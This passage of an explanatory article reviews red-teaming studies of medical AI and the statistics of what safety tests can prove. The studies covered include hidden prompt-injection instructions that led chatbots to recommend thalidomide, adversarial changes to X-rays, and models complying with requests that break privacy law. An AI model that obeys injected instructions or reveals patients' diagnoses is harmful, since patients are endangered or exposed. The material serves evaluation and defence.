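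The article doesn't identify who scored the answers. This matters little for thalidomide but more for scenarios such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, where it may be harder to tell whether a lukewarm mention counts as a recommendation.

In the October experiment's threat model, malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, adds a hidden instruction to the patient's message before it reaches the model. An attacker with that much control could probably also rewrite the chatbot's reply on the patient's screen, without having to fool the model. The attack is more worrying if the same kind of text also works from inside a document the chatbot reads, such as a patient's record. Lee and colleagues discuss that route but did not test it.

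### High averages and single failures

An average score can hide the failures that an attacker would look for. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, tested eleven language models on 690 invented scenarios. The researchers drew these at random from a pool of 1,500 that three clinicians had written, on topics from medication errors to privacy and billing. A scenario could include misleading wording, missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's demographic group. Each answer received a score between 0 and 1.

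The models' mean scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro, CALM v3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each scored zero on at least one scenario, although Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean, 0.973. One zero among 690 scores lowers the mean by only about 0.001, so it cannot be detected from the mean alone.

Feier and colleagues conclude that a model's lowest score and the spread of its scores are better guides to clinical safety than its average. The lowest score is relevant to an attacker, who needs only one scenario that works and can reuse it. But it is an unreliable way to compare models, because it depends on a single answer and tends to fall as testers add scenarios. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 have the same lowest score, 0.53, although their means are 0.887 and 0.979.

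The scoring is another weak point. GPT-5 scored the answers first, although it was also one of the models under test and came second. Human reviewers then checked 760 of the 7,590 answers, including all those from high-risk scenarios. Most of their corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had tended to overrate sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. This is a dangerous mistake when scoring triage advice, and some errors of this kind may remain because reviewers did not see about 90% of the answers. All of the paper's authors work at John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, and their list of tested models gives no developer for X-BAI, the top scorer.

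### Small changes to chest X-rays

When a test makes only small changes to an image, no judge is needed to score the answer, because the original label still applies. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained DenseNet121, a widely used type of neural network, to distinguish between COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. It classified 89.3% of 150 test X-rays correctly.

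They then altered each X-ray with a one-step version of the attack that Finlayson and colleagues ran on their skin classifier. No pixel could change by more than 2.1% of the full brightness range, or about 5 levels out of 256. Accuracy fell to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 69.8%), whereas guessing would give 33.3%. Accuracy fell most on normal lungs, from 78% to 42%, so the attack produced many false alarms. It also made the classifier miss 28% of the COVID-19 cases, all of which it had previously recognised.

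Blurring the altered images as a simple defence lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%, probably because it removed detail that the classifier needed. Taking a majority vote over several flipped or shifted copies of each image raised accuracy to 72.7%, still well below the original level.

A stronger attack would probably cause more errors. When the researchers roughly doubled the limit on changes to 4.3%, accuracy rose slightly, to 64.0%. A larger limit cannot make the classifier safer, because an attacker could still use the smaller changes, so the one-step attack must have missed changes that would have caused more failures. The 20-step version left the skin classifier with no correct answers, although the two classifiers are too different for a direct comparison. Accuracy measured after an attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best attacker.

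Gabriel and Yusuf's study is a small preprint, and they trained the classifier themselves on only 600 images. Their exact figures may not apply to a commercial product trained on many thousands.

### How much testing lies behind these figures?

People can also carry out the attacks. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested ChatGPT with 376 different prompts, and six medically trained reviewers re-examined the answers. The studies differ widely in the number of inputs, the number of attempts per input and the choice of judge.

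| Study | Systems tested | Inputs and trials | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, exam questions | 16 language models | 100 questions per model, up to 5 rounds each | Known correct answer |
| Pan and colleagues, HealthBench | 6 language models | 192 cases, 1 alteration each | GPT-4.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, main test | 3 language models | 12 scenarios, 3 attacked and 3 control runs per model | Not stated |
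| Lee and colleagues, strongest models | 3 language models | 1 scenario, 5 attacked and 5 control runs per model | Not stated |
| Feier and colleagues | 11 language models | 690 scenarios, 1 answer per model | GPT-5, with people checking about 10% |
| Gabriel and Yusuf | 1 image classifier | 150 X-rays, 1 alteration each at every size of change | Label of the original X-ray |
| *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* | ChatGPT | 376 prompts from 80 participants | Six medically trained reviewers |

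Some totals overstate the amount of evidence. The 108 attacked conversations in Lee and colleagues' main test come from only 12 scenarios, and a model that fails a scenario once will often fail it again. These conversations therefore provide less information than 108 separate scenarios would.

These samples are large enough to show that an attack usually works, since a success rate near 94% is obvious after a few dozen trials. They are far too small to show that a system fails only once in ten thousand attempts.

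### Failures without an attacker

Several of the highest failure rates come from tests that involve no attack. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that a model could not fulfill without breaking US or EU privacy law, such as a request for a sick note that reveals the patient's diagnosis. A busy clinician could make such a request by accident. On average, the models complied with 86% of these requests when asked directly and 67% when instructed to follow privacy law. The researchers then disguised the requests, for example as a kindness to the patient, but tested the disguised versions only on models that the legal reminder had made less likely to comply. The most resistant of these, Claude Sonnet 4, still complied in 73% of cases.

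The same group reports that in another test, widely used models made factual errors or unsafe recommendations in more than 74% of cases. The researchers did not try to trick the models, but they used 131 prompts that had already caused GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make mistakes. Such prompts will give a much higher failure rate than a random sample of patients' questions would. An automated checker scored the answers. It was right 81.9% of the time in a trial on 260 answers of known quality, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for its errors.

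Patients can also cause failures by writing the way they normally speak. Gabriel and Yusuf gave two language models 20 short case descriptions in standard English and in Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, diagnosed 16 cases correctly in English and 13 in Pidgin. NatLAS, a model designed for Nigerian languages, diagnosed 17 correctly in English and 11 in Pidgin. These numbers are rough because there were only 20 cases, but a clinic that serves Pidgin speakers could include their messages in its test distribution and measure the failure rate more precisely.

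### How realistic are the tests?

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how medical language models cope with altered or misleading inputs. Two physicians judged whether each test resembled something a practising clinician could plausibly ask in routine work. They rated 11 studies plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. The plausible tests included questions from cancer patients that rest on a false assumption. In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the reason was deceptive intent, such as hiding instructions in an image or asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right.

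Chang and colleagues put both *Beyond Benchmarks* and *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* in the implausible group. Their entry for *Beyond Benchmarks* lists only multiple-choice questions and no expert involvement, so the entry probably describes an early version without the HealthBench cases and the physicians' checks.

The review's criterion makes sense for judging how a model will perform in ordinary use, which most of the 33 studies do little to show. It is less suitable for judging security, because attackers intend to deceive by definition. It would class the fraudulent dermatologist's altered photograph as implausible, although he has an obvious reason to submit it. A more useful criterion for an adversarial test is whether someone with the stated motive and access could supply the input. A hidden instruction in a medical record meets that criterion, but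 a reversed exam question doesn't, since it is hard to see who would gain from asking one.

Pan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They rate typing errors and misinformation from patients as highly plausible, information overload as moderately plausible, and reversed questions as the least plausible. In a separate test of bias with 415 cases, one of the more realistic alterations shifted the models' recommendations in 81% of cases. It added a sentence that appealed to authority, recent experience or a similar influence. Changing the patient's ethnicity, income or similar characteristics shifted recommendations in 24% of cases. The evidence on misleading hints is not entirely clear, because Pan and colleagues call them "highly effective" on exam questions in one passage of their preprint and "notably ineffective" in another.

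The Munich Center for Machine Learning, where several of the researchers work, announced the results under the title *Gaps in the Benchmark: Why Medical AI Fails in the Real World* (2026). The study gives reasons to expect real-world failures, but the researchers did not observe any system in use with patients.

### From laboratory results to attacks on patients

The models in these studies are no longer current. Pan and colleagues tested versions dated between August 2024 and June 2025. A newer model may resist an old attack and still fail against a revised one. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in the first experiment by Lee and colleagues, but the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four of five conversations under the refined attack. Both the model and the attack had changed, so these results don't show which model is safer.

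Pan's and Lee's groups also tested language models directly, whereas a patient would use a finished product. The product might add filters that block suspicious messages, or restrict the chatbot to a few topics. It might also connect the model to patients' records, which would give attackers another way to attack it. The product's failure rate could therefore differ considerably from the model's.

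Laboratory success rates don't measure how often people attack medical AI systems. If 94% of attacks on a triage chatbot succeed and one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, about 9 conversations per million end in a successful attack. That number rises to about 9,400 per million if one conversation in 100 is an attack.

The studies above do not report that frequency, and the accounts of the threat rely on hypothetical examples. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone ordering a poorly secured system to list every patient with HIV. Lee and colleagues call their attack conceptual. To support the claim that it is realistic, they cite demonstrations of prompt injection in web search and document-processing software, not an incident in a hospital.

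Even a reliable count of past attacks could quickly become outdated, because the motive to attack depends on how people use the system's output. A fraudulent dermatologist would have little reason to alter photographs for a classifier that only gave him a second opinion. He would have a reason once an insurer relied on the classifier's answers, even if the software stayed the same.

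## What does a test with no failures prove?

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the triage chatbot answers 1,000 independent adversarial prompts without a failure, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could be as high as 0.30%, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to a tenth takes ten times as many prompts. The limit is higher if the prompts resemble one another, if the judge overlooks failures, or if the manufacturer wants a separate guarantee for each kind of harm.

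### The rule of three

Let p be the chatbot's failure rate on the test distribution, and suppose a tester draws n prompts from it independently. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This p is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at that level of confidence. For 1,000 prompts it is 0.299%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

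Surgeons had treated an absence of reported injuries as if it meant there was no risk. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series and 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

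*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a medical language model. The system flagged all 206 patients in whom a clinician had found a significant prescribing problem. The 95% interval for the share of such patients it catches runs from 98.2% to 100%, so it might still miss as many as one in 55. The test also recorded no failures only because it counted partly correct descriptions of the problem as successes. The system described the problem correctly in 121 of the 206 cases and only partly correctly in the other 85.

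The "95%" is how often the test would catch a chatbot whose true failure rate equals the bound. It is easy to misread as the chance that the true failure rate is below the bound. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one failure in 1,000 prompts, and 100 manufacturers each submit a chatbot that fails on three in 1,000. About five would pass all 1,000 test prompts by luck. Each pass would be a false certification, meaning approval of a system whose true failure rate is above the acceptable level. The share of approved systems that are bad also depends on how many bad ones manufacturers submit.

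The upper bound is a worst case, and the true failure rate is probably lower. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which would be 0.04% for 1,000 prompts with no failures. They want a figure that lets a hospital compare two procedures. But people will rely on a certificate even if the system is worse than expected, so the upper bound is the safer figure to state.

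### When a few prompts fail

The same reasoning works if the chatbot fails on k of the n prompts. The tester looks for the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k.

The solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound, introduced in 1934. When k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a test with no failures. For 1,000 prompts, the bound rises from 0.30% with no failures to 0.47% with one, 0.77% with three, and 1.05% with five.

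Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, explains that the bound is conservative, meaning that at least 95% of tests produce a bound above the true failure rate, whatever that rate is. Other methods give slightly tighter bounds but sometimes fall short of the stated confidence. Scholz prefers the conservative method for rare accidents and defects, and it also makes sense for a chatbot that might tell a heart attack patient to go to bed.

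The tester also needs more prompts if the system fails on any of them. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures, 473 with one and 773 with three. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on a method for testing control software, notes that the required number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

### An attacker with as many tries as the tester

Suppose the chatbot has passed its 1,000 prompts but its true failure rate is exactly at the bound. An attacker draws 1,000 new prompts independently from the same distribution. The chance that none of them works is again 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and succeeds about three times on average. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule of three for drug reactions by saying that if none of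 n patients had the reaction, three of another n patients quite possibly could.

If the failure rate is 0.04%, the best estimate, the attacker still has a 33% chance of at least one success. To hold that chance to 5%, the failure rate must be no more than about one in 19,500. To show this, a tester would need to run about 58,400 prompts without a failure, or 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. Each attempt may also take the attacker much less effort than it takes the tester. A tester needs someone with medical knowledge to check every answer, but a patient who wants to hear that no hospital visit is necessary can see at once whether the chatbot has said so.

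### How many trials, and how many hours?

A regulator could choose a failure rate, p, that it considers unacceptable and calculate how many trials would keep the chance of false certification below 5%. If the system must pass every trial, the regulator needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is below 0.05. The table uses sample sizes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) and assumes that a clinician spends five minutes on each answer and works 40 hours a week.

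| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Clinician hours | Working time for one clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 | 14 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 24,964 | 12 years |

A small company could manage the first two rows. The third would need a team, and the hours double if two clinicians check each answer independently, as studies of disputed medical judgements often require. For software in general, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a limit of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion runs without a failure. A computer can sometimes run and score a program that many times, but no group of clinicians could read that many answers.

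These figures assume that the manufacturer runs one test and fixes its size in advance. Suppose a manufacturer submits 14 versions of its chatbot, each with a failure rate of 0.30%, for separate tests of 1,000 prompts. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. A certificate therefore needs to disclose the earlier attempts.

The prompts must also be new to the developers, who could otherwise have trained the chatbot to pass them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tunes the instructions for a model that screens out attacks. It uses one set of examples to generate candidate instructions, a second to select and certify them, and a third for the final evaluation.

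### How much should a clean result change a regulator's mind?

The upper bound does not distinguish between the failure rates below it. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours one specific rate over another. Kaur, who works in the research group of the security company APIsec, says that the mathematics is elementary and that the central bound dates from 1983. The paper's contribution is to work out what the mathematics implies for the design of safety tests.

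Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system is unsafe and fails at rate p. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate rp, where Kaur usually sets r to one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the old odds multiplied by Λ. A value of Λ near 1 barely changes the odds, and a value near 0 makes the unsafe hypothesis much less likely. The next table applies the formula to the chatbot's 1,000 clean prompts, for a regulator who initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

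| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance the chatbot is unsafe after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.95 | 49% |

The same test almost settles which hypothesis is true in the first row but gives almost no evidence in the last. If failures are very rare under both hypotheses, the regulator would expect to see no failures whichever one is true.

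Kaur uses this to divide harms into two regimes for a given test budget. If a clean result has to multiply the odds by τ or less, and the tester can afford N independent trials, the boundary is at a failure rate of about

−ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

A clean result within the budget is strong enough if the unsafe rate is above the boundary, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts are. With 1,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 720. With 100,000 prompts, the boundary falls to about 1 in 70,000. Kaur argues that testers should stop enlarging their test sets for harms below the boundary and look for other kinds of evidence.

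The threshold τ can reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers approving an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the system is safe, τ is 0.01. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 trials without a failure for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. If a clinician spends five minutes on each answer, 92,097 trials take about 7,700 hours.

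These requirements are higher than those in the table of clinician hours because the test must distinguish an unsafe rate from one half as high, whereas the simple bound only has to rule out the unsafe rate. The number of trials therefore depends on r. Reducing the odds tenfold at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 trials if the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, but only about 2,560 if it is a tenth. A regulator using this method would need to justify both rates, and Kaur acknowledges that published estimates of failure rates are sparse.

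Kaur also reports that, in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 750. This comparison can mislead, because a single failure can also favour the safer hypothesis. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe system would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected.

### Prompts that resemble one another

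So far the 1,000 prompts have been independent. In practice, testers often write a few scenarios and produce many versions of each, so a chatbot that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. A standard approximation divides the actual number of prompts by the design effect,

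1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 1,000 prompts form 100 families of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The effective sample size falls to 526, and the upper bound rises from 0.30% to about 0.57%.

Real values of ρ can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a ρ of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) built about 45 questions on industrial maintenance from each underlying rule and found a ρ of about 0.90, which gave a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. Neither study concerns medicine, but a medical test built from templates has the same structure.

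The effective sample size is an approximation for averages and doesn't carry over exactly to a guarantee. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that one set of 1,000 rows was equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each family of prompts has its own failure rate. For 100 families of ten prompts with a ρ of 0.1, it gives a bound of about 0.43%, lower than the approximation's 0.57% but still well above the 0.30% for independent prompts.

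Testers estimate ρ by comparing how outcomes vary within and between families, so they can't estimate it from a test with no failures, where every outcome is the same. They have to take ρ from an earlier version of the chatbot or a similar test, or assume the worst and count only one prompt from each family. With no failures across 100 independent families, the upper bound is then 2.95%, about ten times the bound for 1,000 independent prompts.

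Repeating a prompt raises a related problem because a chatbot's answers vary. Kaur discusses a 2023 report in which Anthropic tested a Claude model on 328 harmful prompts, took five answers to each, and found harmful answers for four prompts. This result can be used to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Similarly, Kaur counts 100 prompts as one trial if an expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer.

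### A judge that misses failures

A clean result means only that the judge detected no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the judge detects a share s of failures, the tester observes failures at rate sp, and the 0.30% bound applies to sp. The bound on p is then 0.30%/s, which is 0.37% for a judge that detects 80% of failures and 0.60% for one that detects half. With the second judge, the tester would need twice as many prompts to bring the bound back to 0.30%.

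Language models can score 30,000 answers without 2,500 hours of clinicians' time, but they can miss failures that clinicians catch. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. GPT-4o counted 264 unsafe conversations, whereas two physicians counted 282 after settling their disagreements. GPT-4o therefore caught at most 94% of the conversations the physicians judged unsafe. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), each of four language models accepted between 10 and 16 of 50 medical answers that a clinician had rejected, and rejected only one to four that the clinician had accepted. Some of these disagreements may concern how much uncertainty an answer should express, but most of them would make a system look safer than it did to the clinician.

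A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the record it is given. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test, into correct records of AI agents working in a simulated patient-record system. Six language models then judged the records. When they were given only the task and the agent's final answer, they missed 11% or 21% of the most dangerous errors, depending on their instructions, and raised false alarms on more than half of the correct records. When they were also given every action and the system's responses, they missed 3% to 8% of those errors and raised false alarms on 6% to 8% of the correct records. The miss rates are rough because only 12 of the 416 errors were in the most dangerous group, and Ghafouri assigned the danger levels by rule, without a clinician's review.

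Some judges are too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a language model called 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, whereas most of the clinicians did so for only 6.7%. False alarms take up clinicians' time but do not weaken the bound as long as clinicians check every answer the judge flags. At that rate, they would check 440 of 1,000 answers, which would take 37 hours instead of the 83 needed to check them all.

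The tester still needs to know how many failures the judge lets through, which takes a separate test on known failures. The judge would have to catch all of 59 independent failures to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 5%. Collecting them is slow when failures are rare. In the study that found the overly strict judge, researchers deliberately gathered answers that were more likely to be unsafe, and the judge caught seven of the eight that clinicians called unsafe. With only eight cases, the judge could still be missing as many as 47% of such failures, which would raise the bound for 1,000 clean prompts to about 0.57%. Each of the two estimates could be wrong 5% of the time, so confidence in the combined figure is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

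Asking the same judge again adds little information, because it often repeats its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), language models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. In 49% to 77% of the cases where they accepted an answer that a clinician had found incomplete, they showed no sign of having detected the omission. If a judge never detects that a reply to a patient with chest pain lacks the advice to call an ambulance, no number of test prompts will reveal that failure.

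### Separate claims for separate harms

An overall bound can hide a much higher failure rate for one type of harm. Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover ten categories equally, from chest pain to drug interactions. A chatbot that fails on 3% of chest pain prompts and never fails on anything else has an overall failure rate of 0.30%, which equals the bound. If the manufacturer makes a claim about chest pain, only the 100 chest pain prompts count, and if the chatbot passes all of them, the bound is 2.95%.

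The manufacturer might also want all ten bounds to hold at once. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. A standard remedy is to divide the 5% among the ten claims, so that each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The bound for each category then rises to 5.2%. Bringing all ten down to 0.30% would take 1,764 clean prompts per category, or 17,640 in total, and about 1,470 clinician hours.

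Existing medical tests have few prompts per topic. The 690 scenarios that Feier and colleagues used cover nine categories and more than 150 narrower topics. If the scenarios were independent and a model passed all of them, its overall failure rate would be at most 0.43%. For a single category, with about 77 scenarios, the bound would be about 3.8%. The narrower topics average fewer than five scenarios each, and even five passes are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

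*RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving automated graders, calls a claim "unsupported" if the sample is too small to establish it even with the best possible result. A regulator could apply the same label to a manufacturer's claims. For example, showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes at least 59 trials, so that claim would be unsupported after five trials even if there were no failures.

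The weaknesses also compound. If each of the ten categories has 100 prompts in families of ten, ρ is 0.1, and the judge catches 80% of failures, the bound for a single category rises from 2.95% to about 7%.

### The test distribution

All these bounds apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts, and to the system as the tester configured it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one language model's answers to a single prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0. A clean result at the lower temperature would provide little evidence about a product that uses the higher one.

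The choice of prompts matters even more when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker can use a rare weakness in every message, as with the twelve-character string in the first section. If the chatbot fails only on an unusual style of role-play that appears in one in 100,000 prompts in the test distribution, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including no examples of it.

Kaur states mathematically that a test with no failures on one distribution sets no limit on the failure rate on another, unless something is known about how the two are related. If attackers are at most ten times as likely as the tester to send any given prompt, for example, their success rate is at most ten times the tester's bound, or about 3%. If the factor is 334 or more, the success rate could be as high as 100% by this calculation. The factor is a million for an attacker who always sends one successful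 prompt that the tester would draw once in a million trials.

Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity with one another, but only about 0.06 with the real messages. They could still resemble real attacks, since most ordinary users are not attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests. Even such a collection would contain only past attacks, and an attacker who knows its contents can try something else.

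## Can any number of tests rule out a hidden failure?

Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot rule out every hidden failure unless the tester tries every input or knows something more about the system. Several mathematical results make this precise, most of them by comparing a safe system with a faulty one that would probably give the same test results. All of these results rest on assumptions, and most no longer apply when the tester has the right extra knowledge.

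### A trillion possible patients

Suppose a triage service replaces free text with 40 yes/no questions. The number of possible sets of answers, N, is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. The service gives wrong advice for M of them, and the tester has no clue where they lie. A single test then finds a failure with probability M/N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so T tests find a failure with probability at most

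TM/N.

If M is one million and T is 100,000, this comes to about 9%. The tester gets a clean result about 91% of the time, but an attacker who knows one of the million failing inputs always succeeds. The clean result still correctly shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate for randomly chosen answers is below 0.003%. The true rate is about 0.00009%.

One simple fault can make the service fail on a million inputs. If the service goes wrong whenever 20 particular questions receive 20 particular answers, it fails on all 2^20 (1,048,576) ways of answering the other questions. An attacker could learn the pattern from a former developer, or from a patient who found it by chance and posted it online.

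Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help here. As long as every answer is correct, the tester learns only that those inputs are safe, not where the failures lie among the rest. Running more tests raises the chance of finding a failure, but slowly. The tester needs about 3.3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding one of the million failures, and about a trillion if only one input fails.

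This argument does not apply if the manufacturer restricts the inputs enough to test them all. Twenty yes/no questions have only about a million possible sets of answers, and a computer can try every one. Judging the software's advice for each set individually would take clinicians about 87,000 hours at five minutes each, so they would have to write down a rule for the right advice in advance. If the software always gives the same advice for the same answers, passing every test would prove the claim for every input without any statistics. A chatbot that accepts free text has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

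### Failure rates at several clinics

Limited testing works much better for estimating averages than for ruling out a hidden failure. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies how to estimate a system's average performance in several settings at once. For example, a manufacturer might want to estimate a chatbot's failure rate at each of m clinics, with a chance of at most α that any estimate is off by more than h.

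If the clinics' patients send entirely different messages, results from one clinic give no information about another. The number of tests needed then grows in proportion to m/h². Finding only the worst clinic's failure rate is no easier, because the tester doesn't know in advance which clinic that is.

If the messages overlap, the tester can draw from a single pool and use each result for every clinic. A message that is twice as common at one clinic as in the pool counts double in that clinic's estimate. This gives the right answer on average, but the estimate becomes erratic if a few rare messages carry very large weights. The χ² divergence measures how uneven the weights are. If clinic i sends message z with probability pᵢ(z) and the pool contains it with probability q(z), the divergence is

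χ²(pᵢ‖q) = Σ q(z) (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)², summing over all messages z.

The χ²-radius, V, is the largest of these values across the clinics when the tester has chosen the pool to make that largest value as small as possible. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is at most a constant times

(1 + V) log(m/α) / h².

V is zero if all the clinics have the same mix of messages and m − 1 if they share no messages. If there are ten clinics and no message is more than twice as common at any of them as in the pool, V is at most 1. The factor 1 + V is then at most 2, compared with 10 for clinics that share no messages. Wu and colleagues also prove that a tester who draws from a fixed pool cannot avoid the dependence on V, provided no message is vastly more common at any clinic than in the pool. They extend the method to some infinite families of settings, provided a finite number of distributions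 closely approximates all of them.

A tester can treat an attacker as one more clinic with an unusual mix of messages. If the attacker always sends one message that makes up a millionth of the pool, the χ² divergence is 999,999. Covering a separate attacker for each of N possible inputs would give a V of N − 1 and require at least on the order of N tests. The method therefore helps only against attackers whose messages overlap substantially with the pool. It also assumes that the tester knows every distribution in the family, which is realistic for clinics with good records but much less so for attackers.

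### Simple systems with hidden failures

A limit on a system's complexity might seem to help, since a simple system can behave in fewer ways. Wu and colleagues show that this is not enough. They consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Each circuit takes d yes/no inputs, and an output of 1 stands for a failure. A tester can try any T inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results, and must then estimate how many of the 2^d possible inputs fail, to within K. If

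T(2K + 1) ≤ 2^(d−2),

no tester can do this with a success probability of at least two-thirds for every circuit, even when the circuits are quite small.

The proof uses a guessing game. A coin toss chooses between a circuit that never fails and one that fails on a run of 2K + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, where the inputs are ordered by reading each set of answers as a binary number. The condition above ensures that the tester hits the run at most a quarter of the time. Otherwise the tester sees no failures with either circuit and must still estimate how many inputs fail. An estimate of K or less is too low by more than K if the circuit contains the run, and a higher estimate is too high by more than K if the circuit never fails. The tester is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least three-quarters of the games, which is at least 3/8 overall and more than the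 permitted third.

The second circuit can be small because it only has to check whether its input lies between two numbers. For the 40-question triage service and a K of one million, the condition holds for up to about 137,000 tests, provided the class of circuits is large enough to include such a check. Even when the tests outnumber the bits needed to describe the circuit, they don't identify it, because nearly all the results are "no failure", which both circuits produce.

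Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and language models but have not proved them. They also give an example in which testing works. A parity function checks whether the number of "yes" answers to a certain subset of questions is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if a tester knows that a system computes some parity function, 20 random tests will miss a wrong one less than one time in a million. The tester needs to know that errors on untested inputs would also show up on tested ones, and nobody has established this for a triage chatbot.

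### Rare triggers

A system may also behave safely except when its input contains a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. In a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong a tester's estimate of the real failure rate can be. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ the share in real use. L is the difference between the failure rates with and without the trigger, and T is the number of tests. For a tester who draws inputs at random from the test distribution, the expected error is at least

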